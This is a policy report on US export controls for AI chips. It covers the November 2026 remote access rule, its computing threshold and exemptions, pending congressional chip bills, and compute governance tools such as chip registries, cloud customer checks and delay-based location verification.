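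China's conduct supports the argument that the controls help build a rival to Nvidia. Chinese officials presumably kept out most of the H200s that the United States had licensed because they believed Nvidia's chips would take customers from Huawei. But their decision also weakens the case for relaxing the controls, since American permission to sell did little to open the market.

### The case for closing the leaks

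CNAS and Gregory Allen of CSIS believe that the controls work and would work better with better enforcement. Allen told a House committee that China was counting on smugglers to find gaps in BIS's enforcement. At the December hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both demanded that the United States keep advanced chips from China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

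Some supporters of strict controls also stand to gain from them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and the Gain AI Act, which Microsoft publicly backed, would have made it easier for Microsoft to get scarce chips.

Black-market prices are good evidence that the controls have made chips scarce. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if legal supplies were plentiful. But CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Low rents could mean that China had enough chips at the time, or that it had many small clusters unsuited to training large models.

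Enforcement could have been better. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. One was a Californian accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). More prosecutions could reflect better policing, more smuggling or both.

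Chinese developers also rented chips abroad, and even a border crackdown that stopped all smuggling would have left them with access to those chips. Scott complained about both the rentals and the smuggling.

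## November and December 2026: controls reach rented computing

On 16 November 2026 BIS released the remote access rule, which requires licences for AI chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect three days later and does not cover ordinary cloud services. For almost 18 years before that, BIS had told the industry that renting out a computer was not an export, and Chinese developers had relied on this to rent chips they could not buy.

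### Why renting was not exporting

American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and a chip in Malaysia doesn't move when a customer in Beijing rents it. In January 2009 a BIS advisory opinion (a formal answer to a question about how the rules apply) concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS treated software in much the same way. A company could let foreigners use a controlled program on its American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

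These opinions mattered little while few people rented powerful computers. After October 2022, they meant that BIS could refuse to let a Chinese company buy a single H100 while the same company lawfully rented thousands of them abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the chip controls.

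### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help hackers. The rule would not have required licences, and the Biden administration left office without finalising it. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could need a licence if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers rarely know this about their customers' customers, so the warning affected few rentals.

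Congress tried to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS could use the new power only if it found that use of an item might seriously endanger American security or foreign policy.

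The House of Representatives passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, and had not passed it when BIS acted in November.

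Part of the difficulty was deciding which services to cover. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, warned that the bill would affect cloud providers, data centre operators and online platforms as well as hardware companies, and that they would have to check and document their foreign customers much more thoroughly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supported the bill but argued that the Senate's version, S. 3519, defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

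After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten parts of the regulations, lawyers were unsure which of the rule's provisions still applied. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence to receive advanced chips, as they had since October 2023. Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy H100s without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

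### Who needs a licence

BIS closed this gap without waiting for the Senate. It controls the chip rather than the rental, and whether a licence is needed depends on who will use the chip. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip if they know it is for a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under American arms embargoes. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the rule by avoiding questions.

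The requirement also covers a later change of use. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and a year later rents half of them to Alibaba. American regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence before it starts serving Alibaba, even though the chips have not moved. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and has never dealt with an American company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

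Operators also can't avoid the rule by buying servers made abroad. Many American export controls don't apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS ruled out that exception here, so a controlled chip stays controlled when a Taiwanese company builds it into a server.

BIS will review applications case by case, whereas it normally refuses licences for data centres that Chinese companies own outside China. The effect of the rule will depend on how many rentals BIS approves and on what conditions. Even if BIS approved most of them, applicants would have to tell it who was renting the chips, which it could not learn from export records. In January 2026, BIS had already required anyone applying to sell H200s to China to provide lists of remote users.

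The rule covers data centres overseas. A chip in Virginia has never been exported, so Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips inside the United States without a licence. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control access to those chips too. American officials can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia and question its owner, which is much harder in Johor.

### What 12 million TPP buys

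BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

The B200s would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and draw about 0.6 megawatts. The threshold is less than half the amount the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a licence.

TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, so the threshold limits the computing power a customer can use at one time but not how long the customer may use it. If a developer trained a model on 760 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and got 40% of their top speed, the total would be:

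760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is very little by the standards of leading developers. By January 2025 the most advanced models had used some 20 times as much, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used more than 200 times as much, about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. It would take 760 H100s over 50 years to do that many. Developers have not published figures for the best models of late 2026, which probably used more computing than Grok 4.

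The threshold looks more generous when compared with the computing used for DeepSeek's V3, which the company trained on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The H800 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so 760 H100s could do the same work in at most about five and a half months. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model as large as V3 on rented chips without a licence. But V3 came out in December 2024, and a developer who took until mid-2027 to do the same would be far behind, unless better methods had made it possible to train a much better model with the same amount of computing.

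The threshold restricts running models less than training them. A trillion-parameter model fits on 16 H100s, so 760 H100s could run 47 copies, each answering many users at once. That is enough for a start-up or a government department, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### Linked data centres

An operator might try to stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer's work between several buildings, so BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites count as linked even if their only connection is digital.

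This works well against training, which needs chips that constantly exchange results. A developer who spread one training run over ten sites would have to link them, and BIS would count them together. But each copy of a finished model runs alone, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in all, and run the same model at every one.

The rule's effect also depends on whether BIS counts customers' chips together or separately. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 80 H100s in one data centre would together exceed the threshold, although none of them could train a leading model. If BIS counts them together, the data centre needs a licence for work that hardly affects national security. If it counts them separately, a large company could spread its orders among smaller firms that appear independent. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the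 counting method as key issues for companies to raise with BIS. It also suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The controls exempt commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop shows a customer or the next video on a social media app. BIS's reason is that such systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exemption spares a great deal of ordinary business, since Chinese retailers and video apps have hundreds of millions of users outside China and need computing power near them.

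The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. A data centre operator can measure electricity use and network traffic, which differ between the two kinds of work, but often can't see the customer's program. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba run recommender systems and also develop language models, so they could truthfully claim the exemption for part of what they rent. BIS expects operators to investigate thoroughly who owns their customers, but operators can't learn from this what a chip is computing.

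### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS named these countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the commerce secretary can add others. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put all five in its middle group, with a cap on each. The new rule sets no caps, but operators in these countries now need US approval for chips they could buy freely in October.

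If a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, its chips can go to the five countries without this licence as long as the government receives monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This exception does not cover the control on remote access, so an American cloud company still needs a licence to rent many chips to a Chinese customer. The examples below show how the two parts combine for customers that are not running recommender systems.

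| Chips and their use | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for Microsoft in Malaysia, used by Malaysian banks | No, but monthly reports | No |
| 1,000 H100s for Microsoft in Malaysia, rented to Alibaba | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s for a Malaysian operator, used by Malaysian banks | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s for a French operator in France, rented to Alibaba | No | Yes |
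| 500 H100s for a French operator in France, rented to Alibaba | No | No |

The exception gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. In Malaysia, Microsoft can order chips and report them afterwards, while its Malaysian competitor waits for a decision. The Diffusion Rule's conditions for approved operators had similarly favoured large American companies. BIS can defend the difference by arguing that it can more easily punish an American company that breaks the rules. But an American headquarters does not guarantee against diversion, since some of the servers in the largest alleged smuggling case came from an American manufacturer.

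BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may put the people and companies involved on the Entity List.

### Foundries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also affects companies that design their own chips. Since January 2025 BIS has told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless certain evidence shows otherwise. It now accepts fewer kinds of evidence when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. BIS wants to oversee designers who might otherwise get AI chips made in Taiwan or elsewhere by describing them as less powerful. The concern has a precedent in Huawei, which obtained processors made by TSMC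 through another company in 2024.

BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This limits the effect of any control on rented computing, because a Chinese company that trains a model abroad, with a licence or below the threshold, can download the finished weights, and no export control aimed specifically at weights prevents it.

### An unusual author and three deadlines

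BIS normally writes its own rules, but in announcing this one, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had directed the work and written the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, when commentators were predicting that Congress would closely examine the administration's handling of chip smuggling. Whatever BIS's reason for saying this, it still has to process the licences.

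The rule sets these dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, with 30 days' grace for some shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | The period for public comments ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to the listed companies must have a licence to continue |

The February deadline is 90 days after the rule took effect. A data centre that misses it will "face future export restrictions". American power over a Malaysian or Thai operator seems to come mainly from control over future chip sales. Washington can't easily enter the building or switch off the machines, and the installed chips will keep working, but an operator that loses access to Nvidia's next generation will have an outdated data centre within a few years.

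### Lawyers' doubts

Morrison Foerster objects less to the new requirements than to BIS's claims about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, which the firm calls "significant but contestable". If some of those arrangements already needed a licence, operators and their suppliers could face penalties for contracts they signed before November. They would answer that BIS had said in two published opinions that renting out computing power was not an export.

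BIS has a stronger case for future transactions than for past ones. Wiley finds that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not abolish it. BIS can argue that the 2009 and 2014 opinions were about the service, while the rule is about the delivery and use of the hardware, which export law has always covered. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the same chips.

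Opponents can argue that the House had little reason to vote on the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS the power to control rentals, if BIS already had that power. IAPS, which supports such controls, wrote that existing ones did "not clearly reach" computing power rented through the cloud. BIS's case is probably weakest against an operator whose chips arrived lawfully years ago and who only changes customers. The bill would have settled whether BIS could control that operator, while the rule depends on treating the change of customer as a transfer.

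A court may never decide the matter. The 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal rules, and a foreign operator that sued BIS would still need the agency's goodwill to buy more chips. Companies can more easily press for changes during the comment period, though BIS does not have to make any.

### First effects in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose. Its government approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data centre investment between 2021 and the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026.

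Most of the exposure is in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026) gives Johor's operating data centre capacity as 2,632 megawatts, of which 1,654 are in sites shared by several tenants. The credit rating agency S&P told reporters on 25 November that Chinese companies rented many of these shared sites and that some operators might have to find new customers. S&P expected lower rents, lost tenants and extra investment to make it harder for operators to repay their debts.

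Only 0.7% of the space for rent in Johor was empty, the lowest share among the main markets in Asia and the Pacific. This figure counts space rented by Chinese tenants as occupied, so it doesn't show whether anyone else would take that space.

Ten per cent of the shared capacity, about 165 megawatts, could run roughly 124,000 H100s, equivalent to about 6% of all the AI compute in China, including smuggled chips. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of Johor's capacity runs AI for Chinese companies. Some of that capacity serves social media, online shopping and other cloud work that the rule does not restrict.

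Investors reacted first. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that money had not left Johor but had become "more selective", and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A source in Shanghai who had managed a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and the same source said that operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, to secure the price, and had been prepared to pay a penalty for not using it. Some of the cancelled capacity might therefore never have opened anyway. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also notes that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

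On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the US rules and that his ministry would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. He added that Malaysia had seen no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After BIS put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List, the ministry had operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

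One of the listed companies shows why the rule covers "indirect" access. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. BIS would have missed Alibaba if it had looked only at who owned the building or who bought the chips.

Malaysia could lose American customers as well as Chinese ones. The rule exempts American tenants from the new country licence, which might let them replace Chinese tenants, but in the same month Trump announced a separate plan to restrict American companies from building data centres overseas. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimated that the plan could affect only about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, because many services must stay close to their users and the United States is short of power.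 The administration has not settled the details, and Kenanga expects the effect to become clearer in 2027.

### Beijing's warning and the meeting in Shenzhen

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump and Xi met the week the rule took effect in Shenzhen, which hosted that year's APEC summit of Pacific economies. The meeting did not lead Washington to withdraw or postpone the rule.

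On 24 November, China acted more mildly than it had warned and extended the suspension of its mineral export ban, though only until 27 January 2027. That date falls eight days after comments on the American rule close and three weeks before existing data centres need licences. Unless China extends the suspension again, it will have to decide about the minerals before it knows how strictly BIS will treat most of the rentals. This gives Washington a reason in January to be lenient, or at least not to refuse a prominent Chinese company.

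China also has less reason to defend rentals than its access to machines, because a developer that loses its Nvidia servers in Johor may turn to Huawei. But while Huawei remains short of chips, losing those servers would mostly leave Chinese developers with less computing power.

### Three bills in the defence act

Congress was also preparing controls that BIS could not reverse on its own. On 8 December Bloomberg reported that the House text of the annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Both parties supported the measures, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed them.

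Lawmakers like to attach other bills to the defence act because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers water projects and forests. The House had passed an earlier version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Both chambers still had to approve the new text, and the president had to sign it.

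The three chip bills began as standalone measures, and negotiators often change such measures when they add them to a larger bill. The original versions would have worked as follows.

The AI Overwatch Act treats advanced chips somewhat like weapons. Before the Commerce Department could license their sale to China and other adversaries, it would have to notify Congress, which would have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale. Congress already has a similar power over arms sales but has never used it to stop one, because the president can veto the resolution and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. The notice itself might have more effect than the power to block sales, because it would give critics a month to object. Officials approved about ten Chinese buyers of the H200 without having to defend each decision publicly.

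The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorized location. This could help investigators find the chips that Megaspeed allegedly diverted. It would do less to control rentals, because a chip in Johor that Alibaba uses remotely is still at its declared location. The remote access rule complements the act because it concerns who uses a chip.

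The MATCH Act would press allied governments, above all the Dutch and Japanese, to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' products. Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines and on the engineers who maintain them, so a ban on servicing could reduce output at existing plants. But ASML and its Japanese competitors would lose sales and service income in China, and their governments would have to enforce a policy set by Washington.

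## Options for governing computing power, and how each would work

Export controls are one form of compute governance, in which governments use chips and data centres to observe, limit or direct AI development. Researchers have proposed many others, from a register of every AI chip to inspections of a rival's data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the theory behind most of them. Data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI, are easy to copy and share. Computing power, they argue, is a better place to intervene because of four properties:

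- It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply is concentrated, because a few companies dominate the key steps of production.

The paper's 19 co-authors disagree about which policies would be wise. Since they wrote it, training models has become cheaper, and developers now use far more computing power to run them.

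### How well the four properties hold

At 40% of their top speed, about 32,500 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With cooling and other overheads, they would draw about 43 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But an Epoch AI study of language models up to 2023 found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a tenth as many chips could reach the same performance 27 months later, drawing about 4 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory.

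Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of what the leading models of the time had used. A much larger run divided this way would still need as much electricity in total as one at a single site, but inspectors would have to find many medium-sized sites and work out that they were part of the same run.

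A government that withholds chips can stop a company from training a large model, but the company can still download one. A trillion-parameter open model runs on 16 H100s, and much smaller ones run on a gaming computer. As more computing is used to run models, governments regain some power to limit who can use them. If a model does its best work only after long reasoning, a group with the model but few chips can get only a little of that work each day.

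Operations remain easy to count, but the count has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. It leaves out the computing a model uses when it reasons and, when a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, the computing used to train the larger one. If three cloud companies each host part of a training run, none of them can count all its operations.

The concentration of supply has held up best, because better software doesn't create new chip factories. Small models make it matter less, since they can run on chips from factories that Washington doesn't control. Even some large commercial services no longer need American chips, as DeepSeek's use of Huawei's Ascend 950 shows. But Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

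The theory therefore applies much better to the largest current training runs than to small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold. About 33 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days. They would fit in five servers, too few to detect from satellite images or electricity use.

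### Chip registries and inspections

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, and every owner would report where the chip was and when it was sold or scrapped. Officials could then choose chips at random and ask their owners to show that they still had them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Inspectors can visit the data centre or direct its staff through a live video tour. They can also tell the owner to send certain chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to fetch them from another country unnoticed.

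Random checks need surprisingly few chips. If a share *p* of an operator's chips is missing and inspectors ask for *n* of them, the chance of discovering the loss is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an operator had secretly sold 10% of its chips, inspectors who asked for 29 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of discovering it. If it had sold 1%, they would need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. These numbers are almost the same for an operator with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000.

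Sending in a few chips would not disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The US government would pay more, since its embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a fake. Visits would cost even more. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt this would be enough and suggest BIS accredit private auditors.

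Inspectors also have to check that the chips are real. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China. Predictable visits make such deception easier. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill's March version provides for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

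Experts disagree about the embassy method. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective, while CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* favours only physical inspections and the delay-based checks described below. The CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that mail-in and video inspections were not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an owner could send a different chip with a copied serial number, so their high rating is justified only if embassy staff switch the chip on and check its electronic identity.

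No central registry of AI chips existed in 2026. BIS required inventory logs and half-yearly reports only from data centres in a special approval programme. A new registry would initially miss many of the chips already in use because small resellers sold them. American officials would need foreign governments' help to trace those chips.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could carry out many of the checks that governments can't. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim et al., 2024) proposes using them as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The companies would keep records, verify their customers' identities, and help enforce the rules, much as banks already do to combat money laundering.

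A provider would begin by establishing who owns and controls a customer. It would then add up the computing the customer used, which it can do without reading the customer's data. Suppose a company rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds:

5,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 5,184,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is the most the chips could do at full speed, so the provider can be sure the customer did not complete a run of 10²⁶ operations on these machines. It can't tell from this figure whether the customer trained one model or answered millions of questions. Electricity use and network traffic give clues, but a customer that wanted to hide its work could disguise them.

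In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed customer checks that would have covered part of this scheme, but it never finalized them. The checks would also have applied to American cloud companies' foreign resellers. Providers would have had 15 days to report a training run of concern, and the department could have ordered them to cut off particular customers.

The remote access rule of November 2026 brings back some of these checks indirectly, because to tell whether it needs a licence, a data centre operator has to know who its customers are and how much computing they get. But the rule doesn't require general reports on large training runs, and it doesn't cover an American company training a dangerous model in Texas.

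Identity checks are cheap compared with the price of thousands of chips. The greater drawback is the risk to privacy and trade secrets, since records of computing use reveal a good deal about a developer's plans. To total the work a customer had split among several providers, a regulator would need records from all of them, and a provider in an uncooperative country could refuse to hand them over.

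### Thresholds on training compute

A government can also place duties directly on the developers of large models. It sets a number of operations, and any developer whose training run exceeds it must test the model, protect it from theft or report to a regulator. The developer can estimate the total before training starts. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers use this rule of thumb:

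operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Llama 3.1 exceeds this threshold, so its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. California's law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The American federal government has no such threshold in force, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and BIS removed the control on model weights in November 2026.

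Compute thresholds cost governments little and exempt small developers, but they become outdated quickly. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a third of the EU's threshold, yet it came close to the best models of its time. Lowering the threshold would cover more such models, along with many harmless ones.

The European Commission can apply the duties for models above the EU's computing threshold to a model below it if that model's abilities or reach warrant them, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous. Officials can therefore use the threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine. The threshold can't by itself stop anyone from training a model, and regulators need cloud records or access to the developer's data centres to check its figures.

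### Location verification

A government could estimate a chip's location remotely by measuring how long the chip takes to reply to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored on the chip and sends back the result, and the server times the exchange. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways:

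greatest distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is across the border in Johor. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there by fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, and so not in mainland China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses Malaysia to make the same point. The chip may still not be in Johor, since Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within that distance.

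A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, so it could have been smuggled to Shanghai or be in Johor with a poor connection. A late or missing reply gives investigators a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence of where the chip went.

More servers improve the estimate of a chip's location, because the chip must be within range of every server that gets a quick reply. If the data centre is near a border, the servers need to be very close to it. To show that a chip has not moved 100 kilometres into China, a server beside the data centre would need an answer within 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

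Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the formula allows. Software can use typical network speeds to narrow the estimate, but a well-equipped smuggler might have a connection faster than that. The 1,000-kilometre limit applies to signals in fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the absolute limit for a 10-millisecond reply is 1,500 kilometres, still well short of mainland China.

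IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Satellite navigation is accurate to a few metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and anyone with cheap equipment can fake them.

A correct reply also proves only that the secret key is nearby. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its particular hardware characteristics, and did so with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Nobody has shown that this works for millions of chips.

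Location checks work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they can't find one stored in a crate or warehouse. They also don't reveal who is using a chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out.

### What location checks would cost

According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, existing chips would need only a software update to verify their location, and fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million to develop the update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest figure is about $2 for each chip Nvidia will make in 2026.

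CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. But CSET stresses that location verification has serious limits and would mainly generate leads. It recommends sending inspectors to follow up on those leads, and letting companies test different methods before BIS settles on one.

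In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

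Researchers also differ on timing. Avellar and Grunewald think delay-based checks could begin within about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows two to four years. A treaty between rivals would need a system that could withstand a hostile government, which takes longer to build than one meant to catch ordinary smugglers.

### Nvidia's own software

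In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own optional software that reports the condition and use of a customer's chips. Customers install it themselves, and it can read information from the chips but can't change how they work. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the software, now named Fleet Intelligence, uses communication delays and other measurements to estimate where chips are.

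On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang faced the House committees, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. At the time, the software covered just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Nvidia will make in 2026.

The requirement shows that a chip company can start location checks before any law requires them, but only for customers who want to keep buying from it. The requirement also relies on the seller to monitor its own buyers, and Nvidia loses revenue if it finds that a large customer is a smuggler. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid this conflict of interest.

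### Limits built into chips

Location checks give officials information they still have to act on, but some researchers propose having the chip itself enforce a rule. In one design, a secure part of the chip accepts a signed licence for a set period or number of operations, counts down, and slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. A smuggled chip would become useless once its owner could no longer get a new licence.

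Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that could exchange data at full speed with only a limited number of others, which would make them poor at large training runs but leave them useful for smaller jobs. Such a limit would have to be much stricter than BIS's 2022 limit on the speed of links between chips, which Nvidia got around with the H800. Chips could also be designed not to start a very large run until several parties had approved it, so that no company or government could decide alone.

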